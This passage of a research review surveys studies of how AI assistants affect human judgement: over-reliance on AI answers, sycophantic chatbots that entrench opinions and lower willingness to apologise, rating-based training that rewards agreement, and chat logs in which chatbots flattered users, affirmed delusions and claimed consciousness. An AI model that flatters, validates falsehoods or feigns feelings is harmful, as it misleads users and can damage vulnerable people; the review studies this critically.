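Participants got 73.5% right, almost the same as if they had followed the AI every time (73.3%). They added something useful when the AI gave a statement even odds, getting 62% of those right. When the AI was more than about 70% sure, they did worse than if they had followed it.

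The main cause was overconfidence in what people had found out for themselves, not distrust of the AI. When participants said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how people combined the two sources. For a claim that starts at even odds, their estimates amount to

person's odds = (AI's odds)^0.8 × (odds from the person's own evidence)^1.6

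A Bayesian with independent evidence would set both exponents to 1. Suppose the AI gives a claim an 80% chance, or odds of 4:1, and the person's own evidence would justify 30%, or odds of 3:7. Multiplying these gives 12:7, so the claim is 63% likely. With the estimated exponents, the person arrives at 44% and overrules the AI.

This looks like confirmation bias but probably has a different cause. Participants saw the AI's probability before they looked anything up, and the statements were politically neutral, so most had no earlier opinion to defend. Someone with a strong opinion might give the AI even less weight.

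People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave even odds. Yet Agarwal and colleagues estimate that showing people the AI's probabilities barely affected the overall quality of the information they gathered themselves. That quality fell most clearly on statements that the AI confidently rated false. Spending less time therefore doesn't by itself show that someone's judgement has got worse.

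These results conflict with Shaw and Nave's less than they seem to. If the chatbot in that first experiment had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have got 67% right, whereas copying every answer would have got them 90%. Copying would have been better with any chatbot that was right more than about 52% of the time. People can follow too many of an AI's wrong answers and too few of its right ones because they are not good at telling which answers are right.

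How the AI presents its answer may also matter. People given only a probability have to find the reasons themselves, while a finished explanation can make them feel that they have understood the problem. Comparing the two experiments can't test this because they differed in too many other ways.

### Remedies and their costs

Having the AI explain its answers often fails to reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending people against manipulative chatbots, reviews earlier research and reports that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. In five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

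Asking people to answer before they see the AI's recommendation works more reliably, at least for single decisions. It is one of several cognitive forcing techniques, which interrupt people before they can accept an answer automatically. But when 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, three such techniques failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

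Users also often dislike these techniques. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which people found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

Answering first could also strengthen confirmation bias, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it against the AI's evidence. Agarwal and colleagues' participants gave their own information too much weight even though they hadn't committed to an answer. Asking people for a probability and what would change their mind, instead of a yes or no, might be safer, but none of these experiments tested that.

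Payment and feedback helped in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, but participants received both together, so it is unclear which mattered. Immediate feedback is possible only when someone already knows the answer. The feedback also made participants wary quickly, because about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People using an assistant that is wrong once in fifty answers would get far less practice at catching mistakes.

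Charging people for help, or making them wait for it, should encourage them to try first, and Wu and colleagues suggest delays and partial hints for this reason. These measures also slow people down and sometimes lead to worse answers. In Wu and colleagues' experiment the help was always correct, and each time people avoided asking for it, they had to place another object themselves.

An assistant could also ask questions or give hints instead of answers. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which practising mathematics with GPT-4 harmed high school students' later performance without it. A version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. In a trial reported in *AI Cosmos* (2026), a system designed for learning produced immediate learning gains 0.56 standard deviations larger than a plain assistant did. Its advantage over a plain AI told to act as a teacher was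 smaller and could have been due to chance, so that instruction alone may provide much of the benefit. But Liu and colleagues doubt that such features solve the deeper problem, since people can still get a complete answer whenever they want one.

Agarwal and colleagues tested a different remedy, in which the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest. Accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 72.3% when people saw the AI's probabilities and decided every statement themselves, and people spent less than half as much time. Hiding the AI's probability for the statements left to people made no clear difference. Dividing the work this way is efficient for checking facts, but nobody catches the AI's confident mistakes, and people get no practice on the statements it decides.

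### When deferring is rational

That arrangement's success supports a serious objection to treating deference as a failure. If an AI is more accurate than a person who can't tell which of its answers are wrong, the person will be right most often by accepting them all. Most people accept a doctor's diagnosis on similar grounds. Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender is not inherently irrational and may be the best choice when the system is statistically superior.

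The objection gets stronger as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, judged 86.4% of the statements correctly when it could search the web. They predict that people who saw its probabilities and made the final decision would get 83.0% right. That prediction assumes people would treat the new model's probabilities as they treated GPT-4o's, but it suggests that insisting on independent judgement can now make people less accurate.

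Still, a person needs some reason to think the AI is reliable on the question at hand. A confident explanation is not enough, since Shaw and Nave's participants also got confident explanations for wrong answers. An AI's good record on facts from Wikipedia is also weak evidence that it is reliable on moral or political questions, where nobody has measured its accuracy in the same way. And if the AI is sycophantic, people who defer to it may just become more confident in the opinion they already had. Even when deferring is the best choice for a single decision, it can be a bad habit for someone who will later have to notice the AI's mistakes.

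Deferring to an accurate AI can also look like overcoming confirmation bias. Suppose a person judges 100 claims. The truth fits their politics on 50 and contradicts it on the other 50. Working alone, they get 90% of the first group right and 30% of the second. They then use an AI that is right on 80% of each group and whose mistakes are unrelated to their own.

Users could copy all of the AI's answers, or they could use it to find evidence and learn to examine both sides equally strictly. The second approach might make them right on 85% of the claims the AI gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong.

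| Claims | Accuracy alone, at first | Accuracy when copying the AI | Accuracy when weighing the evidence fairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth fits the person's politics | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Truth contradicts the person's politics | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| All claims | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Claims the AI gets wrong | 60% | 0% | 60% |

Either way, accuracy rises by 20 points and the 60-point gap between welcome and unwelcome truths disappears. A researcher who looked only at those scores would wrongly conclude that someone who copied the AI had overcome their bias. That person would repeat all of the AI's errors. Without the AI, they would go back to 90% and 30%, because they would still read evidence in the same biased way.

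## What user ratings and records of real conversations show

Testing people with and without an AI on questions with known answers is slow and expensive. Companies can collect ratings and keep transcripts much more cheaply. Wang, Shi and colleagues note in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) that many researchers who evaluate search engines treat user satisfaction as the gold standard. Several recent experiments measured both how an assistant affected people and how they rated it, so they can show whether the two are correlated.

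### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose disputes in which the forum had condemned the person asking but GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants read an AI reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot for eight rounds.

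The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one, in points on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
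| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to the sycophantic version, which made them surer of themselves and less willing to apologise. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those given sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those given critical advice. One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

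In the imagined disputes, outsiders had agreed that the person was in the wrong, so becoming more convinced was probably a mistake. Nobody knew who was right in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had good reason to feel surer. The effects were also smaller in the real conflicts, perhaps because people knew much more about their own conflict than the chatbot did.

The experiments had no group without AI advice, so they can't show whether the sycophantic replies raised people's conviction or the critical ones lowered it. They also didn't test neutral replies. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took attempts at neutrality as approval, which is a problem for any assistant that tries not to take sides.

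### Conversations about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) did include a comparison group. Across three experiments, 3,285 Americans had short conversations with a chatbot. The comparison group talked about cats and dogs, and the others talked about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal health care. Some chatbots were told to validate the person's view, and others were told to question it. Participants rated their attitude and certainty before and after the conversation.

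Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the opposite. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and more often chose to talk to them. They also considered them unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Cheng and colleagues similarly noticed that their participants often called a sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own opinion.

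The first two experiments also included a chatbot without special instructions. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, these standard models had no effect on attitudes. This makes the results easier to reconcile with their own experiment, in which ordinary chatbots did not polarize people. Rathje and colleagues demonstrated a danger from chatbots more sycophantic than the standard ones they tested. Their measures also don't show whether anyone became less accurate, because a more extreme opinion on gun control isn't necessarily a worse one.

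The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts from those of validation. As Hedrih describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026), some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, while others validated or disagreed without giving any facts. The one-sided facts mainly caused the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation caused people's enjoyment.

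A company that measured only how much users enjoy conversations could therefore miss that they are becoming more entrenched in their views. If it toned down the assistant's compliments but kept the one-sided facts, users would enjoy the conversations less but become just as entrenched.

### An assistant that holds its ground

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. They instructed the objective persona to put accuracy before agreement, change its answer only for a good reason, and remain respectful. They instructed a second persona to be mildly sycophantic and a third to be strongly sycophantic. The default persona had no such instructions.

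The researchers first tested the personas with a simulated user. The model answered factual questions, and the simulated user then kept pressing for a wrong answer. The objective persona ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default. All four personas scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test without such pressure, so the instructions changed how easily pressure swayed the model's answers but had little effect on its general knowledge.

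Then 200 people discussed three policy proposals, including a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the personas. On average, people were less satisfied with the objective persona than with the default (3.76 versus 4.41 on a five-point scale) and trusted it less (3.73 versus 4.26, also out of five). They also found it less respectful than any of the other personas.

| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Discussions that changed an opinion | Discussions that strengthened an opinion | Discussions that lowered confidence |
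|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Default | 59.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The first column comes from the simulated test, and the others come from conversations about policy, where there was no right answer to defend. So nobody rated the objective persona lower after seeing it stick to a fact. The experiment shows that instructions that make a model more reliable can also make it less popular, but not that people prefer wrong answers.

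People changed their opinions about equally often with every persona, but that is weak evidence that the personas had the same effect. With only about 150 discussions for each, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. The frequency of change also doesn't show its direction. The objective persona was the least popular, but it may have entrenched people least. Opinions became stronger in 19% of discussions with it and in 26% to 28% with the others, although Naveed and Fain report no test of that difference. Confidence also fell more often with the objective persona than with the default, though the overall comparison of the four personas narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests.

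In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the personas. Those who got feedback from the objective persona added about 15 words, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but the final emails were equally good. The emails were simple complaints to a shop and a landlord, so better feedback may have had little room to improve them.

### Agreement and bluntness

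People may like being agreed with, or they may dislike only the way assistants disagree. Naveed and Fain can't tell which, because their instructions changed both how often the model disagreed and how warm it sounded.

In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from agreement. Half of the replies were warm and informal, and half were neutral and machine-like. Agreement affected how right people felt, how good they thought the reply was and whether they would return, but tone made no clear difference to any of these. The one exception was trust in the assistant's integrity, which agreement raised less when the reply was warm. So people seem to want agreement itself. But the friendly replies that disagreed still blamed the person, and the experiment didn't test more tactful disagreement, such as starting with what the person got right.

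Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Sun and Wang on attitudes to self-driving cars, in which agreement without flattery increased trust. This suggests that people find agreement appealing even without praise.

People who merely read a conversation react differently. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, asked people to rate chatbots from transcripts of other people's conversations. In two samples of about 290 readers each, three aspects of sycophancy had different correlations with trust:

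| Aspect of sycophancy | Correlation with trust, first sample | Correlation with trust, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Excitement about the conversation | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The readers' willingness to use the chatbot followed the same pattern. They liked enthusiasm, disliked fawning and were indifferent to agreement, perhaps because the chatbot wasn't agreeing with them. These correlations don't establish causation. Someone who distrusted a chatbot for another reason might also have been quicker to call its praise excessive.

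Disagreement doesn't always lower ratings. Students in Bo and colleagues' study rated a corrective chatbot as highly as an agreeable one, and participants in Leung and Urminsky's study found broader answers just as useful as narrower ones. These studies involved a faulty prediction model and a question about ageing, which are probably less personal than a quarrel with a friend. People may accept correction more easily when it doesn't reflect on their character.

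User ratings seem to rise as an assistant moves from being critical to being as agreeable as current products, and then to level off or fall slightly as it becomes more sycophantic. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the default persona and the two sycophantic ones, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly lower than the default.

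*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users found its feedback meaningless once they saw that it would validate any position, and some lost motivation when they realised that their confidence had rested on flattery. Others valued the validation and said it had helped their mental health.

If people enjoy validation but become entrenched because of one-sided facts, designers could have an assistant warmly acknowledge someone's reasons and still present the facts on both sides. None of these experiments tested that combination.

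### Why a rational user may rate agreement highly

People may have reasons other than vanity for giving agreeable assistants better ratings. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) describes one such reason in the case of newspapers. A reader who doesn't know how reliable a newspaper is can judge it only against what they already believe. If a report contradicts something they have good reason to think true, the newspaper is more likely to be unreliable. Newspapers that want a reputation for quality therefore have an incentive to slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs.

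The same reasoning applies to an assistant. Suppose a user is 80% sure of a claim and thinks the assistant is equally likely to be a good one, which is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, which is right half of the time. If *p* is the user's confidence and *q* is how often the assistant is right, then

chance that the assistant agrees = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)

The good assistant therefore agrees with the user 74% of the time, and the poor one 50%. By Bayes' rule, agreement raises the user's belief that the assistant is good from 50% to 60% (0.74 ÷ 1.24), and disagreement lowers it to 34% (0.26 ÷ 0.76). The user's belief changes this way even though they have made no mistake and don't care about being flattered.

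Now suppose that users rate an assistant by how likely they think it is to be the good one, and that they are right 80% of the time, as their confidence implies. The table also includes an assistant that always agrees, a possibility these users haven't considered.

| Assistant | Average rating when the user is right | Average rating when the user is wrong | Average rating overall | Overall, if users learn the truth before rating |
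|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (right 90% of the time) | 57% | 37% | 53% | 60% |
| Poor (right half of the time) | 47% | 47% | 47% | 40% |
| Always agrees | 60% | 60% | 60% | 55% |

The good assistant gets its worst ratings when the user is wrong, which is when it could help most. In those cases, users rate it lower than an assistant that answers at random. The flattering assistant gets the highest rating overall. A company that trained a model on these ratings would teach it to agree with users, even though the users were calibrated and wanted only accurate answers.

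When users learn the truth before they rate, the ranking changes and the good assistant comes first, because users can judge it by the facts instead of their own expectations. Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise predict less slant when readers get independent evidence about what happened, and they present evidence from the news media consistent with this prediction. In their model, competition between independently owned outlets can also reduce slant.

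User ratings are probably most trustworthy for tasks like programming, where people can run the code, and least trustworthy for moral and political advice, where they may never learn who was right. A second assistant would help users judge the first one's answers only if it had its own evidence and didn't also agree with whatever users said.

This argument probably explains only part of the preference. In the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, people enjoyed validation without any facts, which is hard to explain as a judgement about reliability. The argument also applies less well to users who expect sycophancy, since they can infer little about an assistant's reliability from its agreement if they think it agrees with everyone.

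### What satisfaction can measure

Satisfaction is a reasonable measure of whether people find an assistant pleasant and will keep using it, which they must do for it to help them. It is a poor measure of truth-seeking, and its errors aren't always in the same direction. In *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust*, people underrated the partisan assistants that helped them, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the better chatbot. So a company couldn't correct satisfaction scores by subtracting a fixed amount for flattery.

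An assistant can also influence people who rate it poorly. In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants who thought an AI had written it trusted the reply less and rated it lower, but sycophantic replies changed their judgement of the dispute as much as they changed the other group's.

Most studies also ask for ratings straight after a conversation, so they can miss harm that appears later. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. Sycophantic AI gave people emotional support immediately, but it later changed how they approached their closest relationships.

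Companies can also infer satisfaction from behaviour, but the same action can have opposite meanings. Wang and colleagues, who built a system to predict satisfaction with AI summaries in search results, give the example of someone who spends more than 30 seconds on a page listed below the summary. The summary may have left a question unanswered or made the reader curious about something else. The reader might also be checking whether the summary is right. If a company counted such visits as dissatisfaction, it would penalise summaries that encouraged people to check.

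### Transcripts of delusional spirals

Transcripts show what people and chatbots wrote, sometimes over months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. One of them died by suicide. Delusions are beliefs that stay fixed despite conflicting evidence. About half of the logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the idea that the AI was conscious.

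The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of more than 20,000 messages per person. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so a small number must have been extremely long.

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message. Six covered sycophancy by the chatbot, such as dismissing evidence against the user's view or claiming to understand the user in a way nobody else did. Google's Gemini 3 then checked every message against the codes.

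| What the message did | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gave grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot summarised the user's statement back to them | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot presented itself as having feelings or consciousness | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User showed delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot claimed that other people admired the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |

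One chatbot told a user that their idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The paper puts the share of chatbot messages with any sign of sycophancy at more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures count summaries of what the user had said as a sign of sycophancy, though a good listener also gives them.

The counts are approximate. On a sample of 560 messages, Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, and the raters often disagreed with one another too. Agreement was barely better than chance on whether the chatbot misrepresented its abilities. Two researchers checked all 133 messages in which Gemini had detected violent thoughts and confirmed only 82.

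Even with perfect counts, we couldn't estimate how common these spirals are, because Moore and colleagues found participants through a support group, journalists and a survey about harm from chatbots, and left out logs without signs of delusion. ChatGPT alone has about a billion weekly users, so the problem could be very rare or fairly common and still produce 19 cases. People whom a chatbot had talked out of a delusion would also have had little reason to volunteer.

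The logs also can't establish what caused the harm. Chatbots may have praised these users no more than they praise everyone else, in which case praise alone couldn't explain why these people came to harm and others didn't. Praise might still be dangerous to someone who is already vulnerable. The users' own claims may also have prompted the praise, since announcing a great discovery invites a reply about its significance.

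Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply attached may have both written such messages and talked for longer.

The transcripts show that chatbots sometimes kept affirming delusional beliefs through very long conversations, as Chandra and colleagues' model assumes. They don't record how confident users were before and after each reply, so they can't test how the model says confidence grows. Researchers could learn more by comparing these logs with those of equally heavy users who had similar mental health histories but came to no harm. If grand praise and claims of consciousness were just as common in the unharmed users' logs, they would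 be poor warning signs.

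## Tests run on the model alone

Developers can also test a model before anyone uses it, by examining how it reasons and how its answers change when they reword a question. Such tests are cheap; the experiments on language models that introduced the Martingale score cost $1,500 in all. They can reveal faults in a model, but they don't show whether those faults harm users or whether a model without them helps users.

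### Entrenchment in a model's own reasoning

He and colleagues designed the Martingale score to detect belief entrenchment in a model's own reasoning. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on three tasks: forecasting events, considering opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and deciding whether a conference should accept a research paper. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. A separate model, GPT-4o by default, read the reasoning and gave the probability of the claim after each step.

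When models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instructions had positive scores, which indicate entrenchment. The table shows the average score for each task.

| Task | Reasoning step by step | Debating a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting events | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Contested opinions | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Accepting papers | 0.06 | 0.14 |

(He and colleagues report 0.086 for step-by-step reasoning about papers, which is the average if the minus signs are ignored.)

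Each score applies to a single step, so even small scores can add up. If a score of 0.10 held at every step, two beliefs that started 20 points apart would be 32 points apart after five steps. Debate seems to have removed the entrenchment in forecasting, where none of the 18 scores differed clearly from zero, but with papers all 18 debate scores were positive. The two columns are hard to compare, though, because a turn in a debate may not be equivalent to a step of solitary reasoning.

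Telling a model to be critical and to consider that it might be wrong barely helped. The average size of the score was 0.072 with this instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. This resembles the old finding that asking people to be fair helps less than giving them something specific to do.

All three negative scores in step-by-step reasoning came from the paper task, when models were told to argue only for what they already believed. This is odd because those instructions should have produced the most entrenchment. The score may therefore not work well on that task.

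Models, like people, could get positive scores by correcting initial underconfidence, but the forecasting results are evidence against this. Models with Martingale scores near zero forecast slightly better than a constant guess of 50%, while a score of 0.04 was associated with forecasts worse than that guess. If the models had been correcting underconfidence, higher scores should have come with better forecasts. But this is a correlation among models that could hardly forecast, and current models might behave differently. He and colleagues didn't find the same link for papers, although *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* says it holds for both tasks.

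The judging model was told to give its own opinion as an independent reader. The score therefore partly measures how the reasoning would sway a reader, which makes it more relevant to users than it might appear. However, the reader was another language model, and only two people checked its ratings, on about 20 problems each.

### Language models on Wason's number task

Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of Wason's puzzle to eleven language models. They counted three of them twice, once with a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, and once without. Each model attempted 80 puzzles with various hidden rules. In each puzzle, it could guess the rule and test a new set up to 45 times.

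For every 100 sets that fitted their current guess, the models proposed between 14 and 72 that did not. Wason's students proposed 179 if their first attempt at the answer was right and 24 if it was wrong. Models that proposed more sets that did not fit their guess generally solved more puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed 66 for every 100 that fitted and solved 73% of the puzzles, while no other model solved more than half.

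But with thinking mode switched on, Qwen3-32B solved 41% of the puzzles instead of 33%, while its disconfirming tests fell from 50 to 14 per 100. The same happened with two smaller versions of Qwen3. For all three models, a developer who chose the mode with less confirmation bias would have chosen the one that solved fewer puzzles.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. The first was an instruction to pick a property of the model's last set and try the opposite. The second was the DAX and MED version of the puzzle, in which the model had to find one rule for each class. The table gives the average share of puzzles solved.

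| Instructions | Six models with thinking | Five models without |
|---|---|---|
| Original puzzle | 42% | 19% |
| Try the opposite | 55% | 25% |
| DAX and MED | 57% | 13% |

The paper's summary reports an average improvement from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the results for models with thinking. For models without thinking, the DAX and MED version hurt performance more than it helped, perhaps because it is hard to keep track of two rules without space to reason.

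The researchers also trained models on reasoning produced under the "try the opposite" instruction. The trained models did better even without the instruction, and they improved on a different puzzle that involves working out which objects switch on a machine. The smallest model also became better at correcting its mistakes in competition mathematics. When told that an answer was wrong and allowed up to five more tries, it solved 60% of the problems in one competition, up from 33% before the training. A larger model improved less, and its gain could have been due to chance.

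These results are encouraging, but Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that most of the hidden rules were broad. According to Klayman and Ha, positive tests fail when the truth is broader than the guess. When the truth is narrower, a model trained to look for a "no" might waste its tests.

It is also unclear whether a model that is better at checking its own guesses is better at helping people check theirs, because neither this experiment nor Batista and Griffiths's tested that. In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, a chatbot without special instructions tended to choose examples that fitted the user's guess, much as the models here tended to test sets that fitted their own. The two tendencies may be related.

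### Seven ways of failing to seek the truth

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* takes a broader approach. Because truth-seeking is hard to define directly, the paper lists seven ways a model can fail at it and looks for a way to measure each.

| Failure | Measure |
|---|---|
| Hiding confusion about basic concepts | Ratings by another model |
| Avoiding offence at the expense of the evidence | Ratings by another model |
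| Repeating conventional wisdom | Ratings by another model |
| Confirmation bias | Martingale score |
| Sycophancy while reasoning | Whether the user's stated opinion makes the model mention fewer opposing points |
| Inconsistent beliefs | How well another model can predict an answer from the model's other answers |
| Claims too vague to test | How much an answer helps another model predict the results of web searches |

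The last measure failed because different predicting models disagreed about which answers were useful. The other six showed some promise. The ratings correlated at about 0.6 with human ratings, roughly as high as the correlation between two panels of experts reviewing the same papers. The evidence for the consistency measure is weaker because the researchers checked it against rankings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the answers they prefer. People often prefer agreeable answers, so a measure that predicts those votes may not measure truth-seeking.

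Improving a model on one measure often failed to improve it on another, as an earlier section described. Accuracy didn't carry over between subjects either. Instructions that made models better at forecasting did not, on average, make them better at judging papers. Training models to think of more considerations and training them to turn considerations into accurate forecasts seemed complementary, but the two worked poorly together.

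This is a serious problem for giving each assistant a single truth-seeking score. Suppose one model scores 90 for consistency and 50 for resisting sycophancy, while another scores 60 and 75. With equal weights, the first model ranks higher, with 70 to the second's 67.5. If resisting sycophancy counts double, the second ranks higher, with 70 to about 63. The ranking depends on a choice of weights that no experiment can settle, and a company could raise its model's overall score while making the model more sycophantic. Publishing the scores separately would at least show which faults a model has. The paper describes its research as preliminary, and better measures might be more closely related.

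### Changing one detail of a question

*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, also proposes publicly ranking models on what it calls epistemic virtues, such as calibration, clarity and freedom from bias. One of its main methods is the flip test, in which a tester asks a model the same question twice and changes only a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, the tester could swap the companies in a dispute to see whether the model favours its own developer, or reverse the user's opinion to check for sycophancy.

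Other proposed tests would penalise hedging that obscures an answer's position, or list every claim a careful reader could take from an answer and check each against sources. Forethought also suggests changing the tests from time to time, so that developers can't train their models just to pass them. These are only proposals, so they don't yet show which models would do well.

Researchers at the University of Waterloo ran a test very like a flip test on chatbots' policy advice. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gives an example in which a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause. When the pause is already in force and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

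The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and presented each plan both as new and as existing. This produced 28,800 answers from six chatbots. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that chatbots recommended going ahead with 70% of existing plans but only 34% of new ones. The results varied little between chatbots.

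ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a recommendation to go ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The two percentages alone give a ratio of about 4.5, so the higher figure probably comes from an analysis that accounts for differences between scenarios.

Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, since change has downsides and somebody presumably had a reason for adopting the policy. But the difference was much larger than it would have been if the chatbots had used this preference only to decide between nearly equal sides.

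The cause is less clear. Models may favor keeping a policy because it requires no action, and PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which models preferred inaction even more strongly than people do. Sycophancy is another possibility, because a chatbot may respond as if someone who works with a policy supports it. The Waterloo researchers found no strong sign of the bias in advice about recipes or home heating.

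A test for sycophancy could miss this bias. If a chatbot advises both a supporter and an opponent of a new policy against it, the chatbot passes the test but still strengthens the opponent's opinion for a poor reason. Seth Wynes, one of the researchers, suggests that users ask for arguments for doing something new, which is another way of considering the opposite.

### Comparing AI with human deliberation

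A model's influence is hard to score on political questions without agreed answers. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares it with the influence of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced material, discuss proposals in small groups and question experts. The organisers measure participants' opinions before and after. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that such deliberation is a fair way to change someone's mind.

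This is the only test in this section that needs human participants. The researchers asked 4,088 Americans about proposals from four earlier polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy and how chatbots should behave. Three-quarters of them spent an average of ten minutes discussing the subject with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The rest talked to a model about travel.

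Across the 65 proposals, conversations about the subject tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, while conversations about travel did not. The researchers see this as a sign that the models' influence was broadly desirable.

On political proposals, the polls had brought the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer on a scale from 0 to 10, but the conversations left that gap about the same. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after the conversations, though not clearly more than in the travel group, whereas the polls had made them less spread out. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might be responsible, but they didn't test this.

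Matching the polls also doesn't prove good reasoning. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, themselves warn that a model could move people in the "right" direction for the wrong reasons, for instance by using faulty arguments or presenting only one side. They therefore don't want developers to train models to match the polls, and they treat a missing or negative match as the warning sign.

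Because experiments on people are slow, Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to have language models play the users, and to recruit people only when a simulation gives an unusual result. Simulated users may be too alike for this to work. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) reports that six models, given the profiles of 978 real survey respondents, produced a narrower range of opinions than those people held. A simulation with that fault could easily miss a change in how widely opinions vary, which is what differed between the conversations and the polls.

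### Whether the scores predict effects on people

Large differences in a model's behaviour sometimes predict differences in its effects. Conlon and Schwardmann's extra-sycophantic chatbots gave more arguments supporting the user's view, and people on opposing sides stopped converging. The model that mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories lowered belief in them instead. A developer could have measured either behaviour without recruiting participants.

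Tests on the model alone may not predict smaller differences in how models affect people. DeliberationBench found no significant overall difference in how six models changed participants' opinions, even though participants rated the models very differently and rated GPT-5 lowest on most measures. If the effects really are the same, no score can predict which model's will be better. But only about 43 people discussed each subject with each model, so the experiment could have missed modest differences. Naveed and Fain's personas also changed people's opinions at similar rates, although their accuracy under pressure differed widely.

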